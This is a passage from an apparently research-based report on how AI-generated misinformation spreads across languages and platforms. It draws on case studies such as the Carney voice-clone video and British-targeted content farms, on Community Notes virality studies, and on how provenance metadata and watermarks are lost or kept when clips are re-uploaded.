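### Translation by the platform

Until recently, someone who spoke another language had to decide that a post was worth translating. Platforms now do much of this work automatically. The table shows the state of translation on the main services. Its sources are Rijo, Corbett's *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (2026), a Meta announcement (2025, last updated in July 2026) and, for X, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026).

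| Platform | What it translates | Who turns it on | Languages | What viewers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Speech in videos | On by default; creators can turn it off or review each dub | 27, mostly to or from English | Set preferred languages or switch to the original track; no complete opt-out |
| Facebook and Instagram | Speech in reels | The creator opts in | English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and five other Indian languages, with more on each platform since | Select "Don't translate" |
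| X | Text of posts | Automatic worldwide since April 2026 | Any language | Switch it off one language at a time |

YouTube opened automatic dubbing to all creators in February 2026. YouTube says it uses watch history to choose the soundtrack for viewers who have not chosen any languages. According to YouTube (2026), more than six million people a day were watching at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025. That figure covers every kind of video, so the audience for dubbed AI-generated content is unknown. Corbett reports that many users outside the English-speaking world find the translations poor and the voices unconvincing.

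YouTube dubs English videos into 20 languages, Rijo reports, but dubs videos in most other languages only into English, with exceptions such as Korean into Indonesian. With 27 languages, there are 27 × 26 = 702 possible pairings of an original language with a dubbed one. English into 20 others and at most 26 others into English make 46, so unless the exceptions are numerous, YouTube covers fewer than one pairing in ten. Dubbing can therefore bring a video in English to audiences in many more languages than one in Thai or Polish.

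YouTube also excludes videos without speech from dubbing, such as the ship and the volcano, which need no translation anyway. For a clip with speech, the dub is an extra soundtrack on the original upload, so the title, description and any AI label should stay with it, as they do in a repost. Translation notices can still mislead, because a reel carries the same "Translated with Meta AI" notice whether it shows a real person with a synthetic voice or an entirely generated scene.

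X began translating posts automatically in the United States in late March 2026 and worldwide on 7 April. Users can turn this off only for individual languages, according to a PiunikaWeb guide (2026). If the clip of the crying soldier had appeared after the worldwide launch, an English reader could have understood the Hungarian post without anyone copying it, as long as it appeared in their feed.

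AI has changed translation more than any other route. The channel administrators Aynalem interviewed in Ethiopia held back claims that looked weak to them, but automatic translation has no person to make that check. False claims may now cross languages more often as a result, though this is an inference, since none of the platforms has published figures on it.

### A border crossed in English

A fake announcement by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney worried American drivers in 2025, and it needed no translation to reach them. *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X*, by the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reconstructs the case. The video gained attention on TikTok the day before Canada's election of 28 April. Its maker took a real speech Carney had given about American tariffs and used Fish Audio, a voice-cloning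 tool, to make him appear to announce that the government would soon phase out older cars. The claim sounded plausible because Canada did have a plan to make all new cars zero-emission by 2035.

The post carried TikTok's notice that its creator had labelled it AI-generated, the caption named the tool, and the video showed Fish Audio's watermark. The account had posted other AI videos of Canadian politicians, some of them plainly parodies. Viewers shared this one more than 83,000 times, over twice as often as they liked it, and DFRLab counted more than two million views before TikTok removed it. Many comments came from people in the United States who were alarmed that a neighbouring country would adopt such a policy.

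After the election, Americans and others spread the video and its claims further. DFRLab found 18 posts with the video on X, and two of them, both from 4 May, drew about 2.4 million and 1.5 million views. Users often added Community Notes. On TikTok, a commentator with almost 200,000 followers who usually talks about American news repeated the claims as fact, without showing the video. That post received almost four million views, and a similar one by another user received 2.7 million.

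The two commentary videos had about 6.7 million views in total, compared with 3.9 million for the two largest posts on X. Platforms count views differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, the claim was now reaching a larger audience without the AI-generated item. The commentators' videos contained no cloned voice, so no watermark reader or AI detector could have flagged them.

AI made the announcement easy to fake, and people then passed the rumour on as they would any other. DFRLab inferred the American interest from comments and the accounts involved, and nobody has measured what share of the views came from each country. The maker's country is also unknown, but the case still shows that the claim crossed from Canadian politics to an American audience.

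### Made abroad for a chosen country

Carney's American audience seems to have found the clip by chance, but some makers target a foreign audience from the start. In May 2026 the BBC's *Panorama* programme and its podcast *Top Comment* traced a set of videos about British decline to such makers. According to Daily Mirror (Sri Lanka) (2026), they found dozens of connected Facebook and Instagram accounts posting AI videos that blamed immigration and Islam. Some clips showed Parliament enforcing Sharia law, and others British cities in 2050 full of rubbish and unrest. A page called Great British People, which claimed to be in Yorkshire, had a manager in Sri Lanka. One of its videos, of an elderly man crying over his pension, had more than 1.3 million views.

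The BBC located other operators in Vietnam, the Maldives, the United States and parts of Europe, and linked some accounts to Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) adds that Meta's transparency tools placed another page, Britain Today, in Sri Lanka. The videos were in English and their makers aimed them at British viewers from the moment of upload, so they needed no translation and, in a sense, did not cross a border either. The BBC's findings cover only the accounts its reporters identified and do not show what share of such videos in Britain comes from abroad.

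Six months earlier, ISD and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, had already mapped 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups run from Sri Lanka for British audiences. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) sets out the evidence. The pages shared advertising copy, gave false British addresses and made the same mistakes in English, such as "fallow" for "follow". One page had previously represented a Mexican church. Together the pages and groups had 1.6 million followers and members, though the number of people is probably smaller because one person can follow several.

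AI was useful to this network but not essential. Its most popular post, with 8.3 million views, showed a real anti-migrant rally in September 2025. The most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, received 123,000 likes. The accounts of two Reform UK politicians shared the network's content, so some British users would have seen it through accounts they recognised. ISD found no AI labels on the network's realistic images.

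The case for a commercial motive is strong. The operator sold online courses on making money from Facebook, and the training videos recommended political subjects because they go viral quickly. Some of the pages occasionally posted pro-immigration content, which would make little sense in an ideological campaign.

The most detailed account of how such work is done comes from an interview in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). A man in Pakistan described running a Facebook page with 192,000 followers, also named Britain Today. One of its videos showed Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, in Islamic dress and insulting Muslims, and drew around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. The man said he earned about $1,500 a month from the page. He also said, in Urdu, that his English was poor and he had not understood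 the posts, but the reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues. It is not known whether this page was connected to the Britain Today page that Meta's tools placed in Sri Lanka.

He sent the reporters a tutorial of the kind he had learned from. In it, a creator asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news and copies a summary of the war between the United States and Iran. The creator pastes the text into CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner ByteDance, which generates a video from it, and then has ChatGPT make the thumbnail. The creator never has to write a sentence in the audience's language, and so can avoid the bad English that exposed the network in Sri Lanka. In this case AI has changed how clips reach foreign audiences as well as what they cost to make, although the man in Pakistan also took real protest footage from X and TikTok and added captions.

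The right remedy depends on the operator's motive. Meta's creator programme pays for views, so stopping the payments could make an operator like this one lose interest, but it would probably do little to deter a state agency with its own budget. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced in March 2026 that creators' pay would give more weight to views from their own region, partly because users abroad were posting about American politics for money. X's owner, Elon Musk, cancelled the change before it took effect.

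Some of the accounts in the BBC investigation may serve a government. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, suggested that hostile foreign campaigns could be behind some of the content, and the psychologist Sander van der Linden called the activity a "new evolution of influence operations". But several operators told the BBC that they wanted engagement and money, and many of the accounts had switched from subjects such as American politics to British immigration, which is consistent with seeking a larger audience. An account's link to Iran or the Emirates shows where it is based, but not that the government there runs it.

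### Editions and templates

An organised publisher can also run a separate outlet for each language. The pro-Russian Pravda network, whose Irish site Erdocia and Walsh described, also has editions for Spain and Georgia. StopFake and its partners found a fake chart claiming that almost 5,000 foreign mercenaries had died in Russia's Kursk region. The chart, which carried the logo of the statistics website Statista, circulated in Spain and also appeared on Pravda Georgia. Website networks published in several languages before generative AI, and machine translation mainly makes each extra edition cheaper. YouTube's automatic dubs let a single channel publish in several languages too.

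Content farms, which are accounts that produce large numbers of cheap videos, reuse a format rather than a finished video. *Content farm videos on Merz, Starmer and Trump* (2025), by the German broadcaster DW, compares three examples. In one, an AI voice told German TikTok users that the government had fixed petrol at €3 a litre. Another, posted on X, told British users of a 10 p.m. curfew, with television and internet shut off at night. The third imitated Donald Trump's voice over pictures of the French and Ukrainian presidents. Each had at least 360,000 views. To make the next video, a creator keeps the dramatic banner, stock footage and narration style, and changes the politician, currency and grievance.

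DW did not establish that one operator served all three countries. The makers may have copied one another or used the same app. British fact-checkers have faced the same uncertainty. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 articles that Full Fact published on such content. Of these, 47 cited an item's resemblance to earlier fakes as part of the evidence. Several clips about lost freedoms shared backgrounds, formatting and narration, and the team thought they probably came from one creator or one creation tool. A search for copies will miss a template that crosses a border, because a clip about German petrol prices and one about a British curfew share neither an image nor a claim.

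A video about foreigners has not necessarily crossed a border. In an article that StopFake republished, the Taiwan FactCheck Center listed 13 YouTube videos from February to July 2025. In most of them, a foreign royal or billionaire falls ill, comes to Taiwan and is miraculously cured. The patients include a Dubai prince, a Danish prince and a Spanish princess. Two accounts used the same title six weeks apart. All the versions flatter a Taiwanese audience, and there is no evidence that any of them came from abroad or spread beyond Taiwan. Lee Yi-chih, who teaches journalism at National Chengchi University, thought the likely aim was commercial, since some of the channels also carried adult content.

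Creators used templates before AI, but AI has made them cheaper. A synthetic voice saves the cost of a narrator, and a creator can have it read in the language of whichever audience earns them the most money.

### How much stays local

Investigators found all these cases by looking for clips that travel, but most false claims do not appear to travel far. In the fact-checks that Quelle and colleagues compared, only about 3 in 100 claims had versions in more than one language. The closest evidence on AI-generated content covers what it is about rather than how far it spreads, and a large share of those subjects are domestic.

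Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues collected 112 Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026 by searching for mentions of AI and adding some that the charity's staff had flagged. An article could count under several subjects. Politics was a subject in 71, and 58 covered content that misrepresented a prominent politician's actions or views. Thirty covered invented charges, fines or limits on personal freedom, and foreign countries or international organisations came up in 43. AI's part in the content was often uncertain. Full Fact stated it without qualification in 33 cases and called it almost certain in another 13.

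The team also judged each item's potential for harm by asking whether the claim was substantially false, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people could act on it and might want to. Forty-six of the 112 had real potential to cause or contribute to harm, and the other 66 had little or none. Of those 66, 24 were in the lower group because too few people believed them. These are judgements about what could happen. The proportions do not describe all AI-generated content in Britain, because Full Fact had already selected the claims it thought worth checking.

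Content about Britain may be made elsewhere. A count by topic puts both the Starmer video from Pakistan and the Sri Lankan pages about Parliament under British politics, so it can make AI-generated content look more domestic than it is. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite the BBC's investigation for a related point, that people can earn money from divisive news whether or not they care about it.

The split between local and foreign content is different in smaller samples from the Balkans. Croatia's fact-checking site Faktograf found more than 60 pieces of misleading AI-generated content, most of them in the previous two years, and 40% concerned Croatia. Despot (2025) reports in *The region is overwhelmed by scams using AI-generated videos of celebrities* that almost all the items about Croatia were financial or health scams, many using the faces of local doctors, journalists and politicians.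 Fact-checkers in neighbouring countries often found the same clips about foreign politics, wars and disasters. In Serbia, by contrast, the site RasKRIKavanje mostly recorded local political material. In April 2025, for example, a representative of the ruling party posted an AI-made picture of protesting students eating beneath a large Croatian flag, apparently to discredit them.

A scammer promoting a false cure in Croatia has to make a local version of the clip, with a doctor whom viewers there recognise, but could be working from any country. A clip of a war or an earthquake needs no local version and can be used in every country where people are following the event. To find out how much AI-generated content comes from abroad, researchers would have to locate the makers of a random sample of clips. That is difficult when the account that first posted a clip no longer exists, as with the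 clip of the crying soldier.

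## Whether AI-made posts spread further, and in which languages

*Spread* is how many people see an item and how many of them pass it on. On X, researchers measure it in views (which X calls impressions), likes and reposts. An item that spreads further does not necessarily cross borders more. Suppose two clips are uploaded by people living in Brazil. One gets a million views, 95% of them in Brazil, and the other gets 100,000 views, 60% of them abroad. The first has ten times the views, but the second has more views abroad, 60,000 against 50,000.

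Two teams have compared AI-generated posts on X with other misleading posts, and both found that the AI-generated ones were more popular. They collected the posts through Community Notes, so the results cover only posts that at least one user considered misleading. Neither team recorded where the viewers were.

### Misleading posts with and without AI

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a note that other users had rated helpful. The posts were in more than 50 languages, with about half in English, 12% in Japanese and 11% in Spanish.

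The team used Gemma 3, a Google language model, to find notes that referred to AI, and counted a post as AI-generated if at least one of its helpful notes did. That gave 6,024 posts, 7.33% of the total. Three people then compared 100 pairs of posts and agreed with the model's labels 92% of the time on average.

On average, AI-generated posts had 40% more views, 48% more likes and 17% more reposts than other posts. These raw gaps combine any effect of AI with the effects of other differences between the two groups. About 87% of the AI-generated posts contained an image, a video or an animation, compared with 70% of the rest, and posts with pictures attract more reposts however the pictures are made. AI-generated posts were also about entertainment nearly twice as often as other posts, and about health a third as often. The accounts that posted them were newer and had fewer followers, about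 596,000 on average compared with 882,000.

The team used a regression to separate these influences. A regression estimates how much each characteristic of a post adds to a count when the other characteristics stay the same. In simplified form, the one for reposts is:

log(expected reposts) = b₀ + b₁ × AI + (content, account and month)

The variable AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 for any other. The content terms cover tone, topic, believability, potential for harm and type of media. The account terms cover followers, accounts followed, age and verification. Because the left side is a logarithm, e raised to a coefficient gives a multiplier. The estimated b₁ is 0.148, and e^0.148 is about 1.16. If a misleading post that isn't AI-generated would get 1,000 reposts, an AI-generated one with the same measured characteristics would get about 1,160. The same method gave 19% more likes and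 12% more views for AI-generated posts.

The controls removed more than half of the raw gap in likes and views but hardly any of the gap in reposts. Posts can still differ in ways the team did not measure, such as how striking the picture is, so AI itself may not be the cause of the 16% difference.

People may share a post without believing it. Gemma 3 rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as low in believability, compared with 62% of the others. The team had told the model that all the posts were misleading, which may have lowered its ratings for both groups. Still, some of the extra likes probably came from people who enjoyed an obviously artificial picture.

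### The most popular one per cent

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied the top posts rather than the average post. Their collection, CONVEX, contains 152,266 pairs of a post and a note about its image or video, from January 2021 to January 2026. It includes notes that raters never agreed on, so it is broader than the first collection but less reliable. The team's examples of the keywords it used to find notes, such as "photo" and "footage", are English, so the collection may lean towards posts with English notes.

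The team classified the posts as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated. Miscaptioned posts use authentic pictures or footage in a misleading context, and edited ones have been digitally altered. Software assigned the types using keywords and Gemma 3's analysis of each post and its note. The team checked 600 post-note pairs by hand and agreed with the software in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the type. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images did not explicitly mention AI. Drolsbach and colleagues relied on explicit mentions, so their figure of 7.33% is probably too low.

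For each post, Chrysidis and colleagues added up the reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month, counting images and videos separately. They then calculated a *virality share* for each type:

virality share = the type's share of viral posts ÷ its share of all posts

The collection has roughly 2,000 image posts in an average month, about 20 of them viral. If 16% of the month's image posts were AI-generated and these were no more popular than the rest, about 3 of the 20 viral posts would be AI-generated. If 5 were AI-generated instead, the share among viral posts would be 25% and the virality share would be 25 ÷ 16 = 1.56, which is also the average the team found for AI-generated images. With 4 instead of 5, the virality share would be 1.25, so the result for any single month is unreliable. However, AI-generated posts were over-represented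 among viral posts in most months, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The table gives the averages for all three types, with the median time before a user wrote the first note.

| Type of post | Share of collection | Virality share | Hours to first note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned images | 60.2% | 0.91 | 9.4 |
| Edited images | 23.3% | 1.02 | 8.5 |
| AI-generated images | 16.3% | 1.56 | 11.7 |
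| Miscaptioned videos | 75.6% | 0.97 | 9.1 |
| Edited videos | 9.3% | 1.13 | 9.8 |
| AI-generated videos | 12.8% | 1.25 | 11.3 |

A virality share of 1.56 does not mean that AI-generated images got 56% more views. Unlike the regression, it also does not adjust for topic or account size. The two studies' results point in the same direction, but the studies are not independent, because both use Community Notes from largely the same years.

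The virality share mostly measures likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' collection, the average post had about 10,000 likes and 1,400 reposts, so likes make up most of any total of the two. Chrysidis and colleagues put likes, reposts and replies on a common scale and found that AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes and fewer reposts and replies than miscaptioned ones. This could affect how posts cross borders, because a repost puts an item in front of the reposter's followers, including any abroad, while a like does so only if X's recommendation system responds to it.

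### Slower notes

Users took about a quarter longer to write a first note on an AI-generated video than on a miscaptioned one. These times cover only posts that eventually received a note, and viewers do not see a note until enough raters agree that it is helpful. Once a video had a note, raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of the miscaptioned ones.

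Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more easily about AI-generated content because it still contains visible flaws and because note writers can cite detection tools, although the detectors in their separate test got worse at recognising newer images. They do not explain why the first note comes later. It may be because a generated clip has no original for anyone to remember, whereas someone who remembers the original of a miscaptioned war video can object immediately.

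The delay may account for some of the extra spread. In X's internal tests during the pilot of the notes system, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. A post that waits two hours longer for its note has two more hours to spread without that reduction. But other researchers found no significant drop in engagement after X introduced notes everywhere, probably because notes usually arrive too late, so the delay likely contributes little.

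Each note is attached to a single post, so every re-upload of a clip like the crying soldier needs a new note. Neither study of X reports how long notes take in each language.

### Real pictures with false captions

Most misleading images and videos on X are real but miscaptioned. Miscaptioned posts make up 60% of the images and 76% of the videos in CONVEX. They are slightly under-represented among viral posts but still make up most of them. Multiplying each type's share of the collection by the share of its posts that go viral gives a rough estimate of what the top 1% contains. About 55% of the images would be miscaptioned and 25% AI-generated, compared with about 73% and 16% of the videos.

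Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, reached a similar conclusion with finer categories. They collected 26,979 posts with images that Community Notes writers had criticised, in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, French, German and Hebrew. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, then sorted the posts by how the image misleads. The largest group, with more than 7,000 posts, had "slanted" images, which give a biased impression of the truth, for example because the text exaggerates what a photograph shows. The second largest had images that merely decorated a false claim, and the third had images that the poster had attached to the wrong person, event, place or time. AI-generated images were about as common as forged ones, such as fake documents. Two of the researchers judged 79% of a sample of the model's labels correct, so small differences between categories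 are not reliable.

The methods also varied by language. Portuguese posts used decorative images unusually often, probably because many were about sport and celebrities. Japanese posts relied more on pseudoscience, and many claimed to predict earthquakes. An average over all languages can therefore describe any one of them poorly.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of notes on AI-generated images and videos rose steadily and jumped after the release of video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. AI-generated posts probably make up a larger share of misleading content now than in January 2026, when their data end. Reusing a real clip is still easy, though, and requires no AI tool.

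### Ordinary posts on LinkedIn

Evidence about posts that nobody has called misleading comes from LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 public posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with a detector that estimates, from 0 to 1, how heavily AI has written or edited a text. They compared posts by the same author so that popular authors who use AI would not distort the result.

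A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts had 1.5% more reactions and comments, or about one more on a typical post with 70. Length explained about 60% of this association, and fewer links explained another third. AI seems to have helped mainly by making posts longer, which authors could also do without it. The data did not include shares, so they don't show how often readers passed posts on.

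Among authors who listed a country, those in Brazil, Pakistan and India had higher average AI scores than those in the United States and Britain. Many of their readers may live in other countries, but the data do not show where readers live.

### AI-written text by language

The amount of AI-written text in a language is separate from how far that text spreads. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In August 2026, 32.8% of pages entirely in English contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English and 20.2% of pages that combined English with another language. Since January 2025, the share had grown by 10.8 percentage points a year on English pages and 4.8 on pages without English. The gap was almost the same when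 they compared pages of similar length on similar kinds of site.

The figure for other languages depends on a weak detector. In tests, the team's main detector caught only 36% of AI-written texts in languages other than English, about half its rate for English. The team corrected for such errors with a statistical model. The basic idea fits in one line:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

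If the detector flags 8% of the pages in some language, wrongly flags 2% of human-written pages and catches 36% of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is (8 − 2) ÷ (36 − 2), or about 18%. With the same 8% flagged, the true share is 12.5% if the detector catches 50% of AI-written pages, and 33%, about the same as for English, if it catches only 20%. More than half of the pages without English were in languages that none of the team's test texts covered, so the 17.0% could be too high or too low, and the shares for individual languages may be far from it.

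Much of this text probably has few readers. AI-written text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as small-business sites, and on 11.6% of pages on the most prominent sites. The estimates leave out short texts and pages behind a login, and Visokay and colleagues state that they do not cover social platforms.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, looked for AI-written text in social media posts in many languages that professional fact-checkers had examined. They ran two detectors and counted a text as AI-written only if one detector was completely certain and the other did not completely rule it out. The measured share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so most of the 2021 cases are probably false alarms or the work of older translation software. On a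 test set of social media texts, the method caught about half of the AI-written ones. If the false-alarm rate is 0.93% and the detection rate is 50%, the corrected share for 2023 is about 1.9%, close to the measured share because false alarms and missed texts roughly cancel out.

The shares were highest in Polish, at 4.7%, and French, at 4.2%. On Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the same method flagged more than 10% of French texts, about 4.7% of English ones and fewer than 0.5% of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. French is high in both collections, but a detector that tends to wrongly flag French text would produce the same pattern. The team did not use one detector for Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because it raised too many false alarms, which lowers the counts for those languages.

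These results are consistent with English leading on the open web, because the two studies cover different kinds of text and the fact-checked posts end in March 2024. Translation could also contribute to a high share in Polish. If someone uses a chatbot to translate a foreign rumour into Polish, a detector may flag the translation as AI-written even though a person wrote the original. Testing this would require matching the flagged posts with earlier versions in other languages.

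### Where the viewers are

If AI-generated posts spread further, they will get more views abroad only if their share of foreign viewers is at least similar to that of other posts. If the shares are equal, 12% more views would bring 12% more foreign views. The share could well be higher for AI-generated posts, because they more often contain pictures, which need little translation. It could also be lower, because many AI-generated fakes concern domestic politics, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found in Britain.

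A post's language is a poor guide to where its viewers are. A Spanish post may have readers in 20 countries, and an English one may have most of its readers in India. X's automatic translation has probably weakened the link further, and both studies of X use data from before that feature began.

To show whether AI-generated items cross borders more often, researchers would need each item's view count in each country and the country of its first known uploader. They would also have to add up the views of all copies, for example by matching fingerprints, because each re-upload starts counting from zero. They could then compare AI-generated clips with miscaptioned clips about the same events to see which group got a larger share of its views abroad. Platforms can already estimate viewers' locations, as geoblocking requires, so they could produce these counts without identifying anyone.

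Without the platforms' help, researchers could use the random national samples of Amarasinghe and colleagues to check whether AI-generated posts appear in several countries more often than miscaptioned ones. But with 500 posts per platform in each country, few clips would be likely to appear twice. The samples would have to be much larger or focus on a single event.

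## What happens to provenance marks when a clip is uploaded again

When someone uploads a clip to another platform, any label from the first platform stays on the original post. The next platform can label the clip only if the new uploader discloses that it is AI-generated or if software finds a sign of AI generation in the file. That sign may be provenance metadata, an invisible watermark or a visible logo, like the Sora logo on some of the weeping-soldier videos.

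A file can still carry a mark when its post has no label. The platform may not read that type of mark, or may read it and show viewers nothing. In other cases, the mark is gone, or the tool that made the clip never added one. Viewers can't tell these cases apart, but the remedies differ. For instance, a more durable watermark doesn't help on a platform that doesn't check for watermarks.

### When the tool makes the file

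The marks a file starts with depend on the tool, its version and the date. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. An OpenAI help page lists both marks for images and only the watermark for audio, and does not list video.

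Clips from the same tool can also start out with different marks. In October 2025, Sora clips normally had a visible logo and Content Credentials. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the version of Sora for software developers added neither, and "pro" subscribers could download some clips without the logo.

Meta AI marks its images by filling in a plain metadata field called Digital Source Type, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, defined the field. Google and OpenAI use the same vocabulary but put it inside a signed C2PA manifest. Meta's field has no signature, so anyone can edit it.

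An invisible watermark needs more preparation, because it has to survive changes that developers can't predict exactly. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission finished in October 2025, describes how developers train such systems for video. An encoder hides a signal in the frames, a simulation damages the frames much as compression, cropping or colour changes would, and a decoder tries to recover the signal. After many repetitions, the signal survives the types of damage in the simulation, but it may not survive others.

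### The first upload

Platforms usually re-encode an uploaded video into several sizes so that it plays on both slow phones and large screens. This breaks Content Credentials because the signed record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the media data that changes completely if even one byte of the data does. If a platform copied the old record into the new file, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail.

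Fritz describes how a platform could avoid this problem by signing a new record that lists its changes to the file and keeps the earlier history. Many platforms remove the metadata instead, partly because of its size. A C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the media it describes. Another reason is privacy, because metadata can include a photograph's location. Fritz points out that a platform could delete the location and keep the statement that the content is AI-generated. Metadata is therefore lost mainly because of how platforms handle files, which they could change.

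In October 2025, the Post's reporters generated one video with Sora, confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The wording was "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI.

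YouTube probably read the credentials before discarding them, since the reporters had used the default settings. A label can therefore remain after the metadata it came from is gone, as long as the platform reads the file first. The test can't show whether the other seven platforms ignored the credentials or read them and displayed nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, says both happen. He told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

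The eight copies may also have kept an invisible mark. OpenAI said at the time that it embedded such marks in Sora videos, but only its own staff could use the detector. The Post established that all the metadata was gone, but its test used one clip from one tool, so it provides little evidence of how often platforms label AI-generated content in general.

### What the labelling audits found

Indicator ran a larger test that same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest did best with images, labelling 55% of them. TikTok labelled content made with its own built-in tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

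Indicator repeated the test in March 2026. This time it used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI to make more than 200 images and videos, and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the posts than in October. The table shows the March results alongside IPTC's account of which metadata each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled | What it recognised |
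|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's signed metadata and Meta's plain field, but not Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's plain field |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's plain field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some images with Meta's plain field, but no C2PA |

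The two top scores probably depend on which formats these platforms read. If each of the three companies' tools supplied about a third of the items, a platform that recognised everything from two of them and nothing from the third would score 67%. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the same score, but LinkedIn missed Meta's output and Pinterest missed Google's. The same Meta AI image could therefore be labelled on Pinterest and unlabelled on LinkedIn.

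Formats alone can't explain Instagram's result. On the same assumption, about 35 of its 105 images would have come from Meta's tools, and labelling all of them would have scored 33%, but it labelled only 15. The device used for the upload also affected results in the March audit, which may explain some of the shortfall. Instagram also relied on the plain field, which anyone can edit, and ignored the signed record, so someone could add the AI tag to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

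The audits can't be compared precisely, because the mix of tools and file types may have changed between them. Both audits, like the Post's test, also covered a favourable case, in which the team posted content it had made itself. Someone who finds a clip on one platform and posts it on another usually has a copy that has already lost its metadata.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024, viewers saw its "AI info" label on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram. These figures show that Meta can label content on a large scale, but not how much AI-generated content went without a label. An auditor can estimate that amount only by posting items whose origin is known.

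On 2 December 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labeling their AI-generated images and videos. This may help when creators post their own work, but it will probably do less for re-uploads, since a person who copies a clip may not know that it is AI-generated or may want viewers to think it is real.

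### Downloads and screen captures

When someone downloads a clip from a platform, the platform's label stays on the original page. The copy lacks any metadata the platform removed at upload. Metadata can also disappear before a clip reaches any platform. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video on his laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata that many services use for labelling.

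A visible logo is part of the picture, so it survives downloading and re-encoding, though someone can crop it out or cover it with a caption. The logo that Venezuela News put on the crying-soldier clip was still there when other accounts posted their copies. The Carney clip showed the logo of a voice-cloning tool, which would help only viewers who knew what the tool was for.

An invisible watermark is also part of the picture or sound, and each new compression can weaken it until a detector can no longer tell it from chance. According to OpenAI's help page, detection can fail for reasons that include compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion, and an audio clip can be too short to check.

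Adding subtitles to a clip changes only a small part of each frame, so a watermark in the picture should usually survive. Dubbing removes any watermark in the original speech, but the picture may still have its own. Google says its Gemini app scans a video's sound and images and reports which segments contain a SynthID watermark. A checker could therefore find that the images in a dubbed clip came from an AI tool even though the new soundtrack has no watermark. If someone instead dubs genuine footage with a watermarked synthetic voice, the scan would find AI only in the sound, and a label on the whole post would make the footage look fake.

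AI-written text is harder to mark in a lasting way. Fritz notes that current methods can hide only a few bits in text, far fewer than in an image. Translation also replaces every word, so a watermark based on patterns in word choice would probably be lost in the translated versions.

A screen capture creates a new file without the original's metadata, because the device records only what appears on the screen. SynthID is meant to survive this step. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists screenshots, cropping, compression and filters as changes after which a detector should still be able to recover the mark.

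In a survey of detection tools, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Unlike a screenshot, a photograph adds changes in angle, lighting and blur. The survey also mentions a Reuters test in July 2026, in which Meta's new detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI-generated images after cropping. Meta said that heavy cropping could destroy the signal from its watermark, Content Seal. People can also remove marks on purpose, and some have built tools that they say can strip SynthID.

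A platform label can travel with a clip only through screen capture, which makes the notice part of the picture if it appears in the captured area. Aynalem found that screenshots already carry claims between languages in Ethiopia. But a captured label would be in the language of the person who made the capture, and the next person can crop it out without meaning to hide anything.

### The second upload

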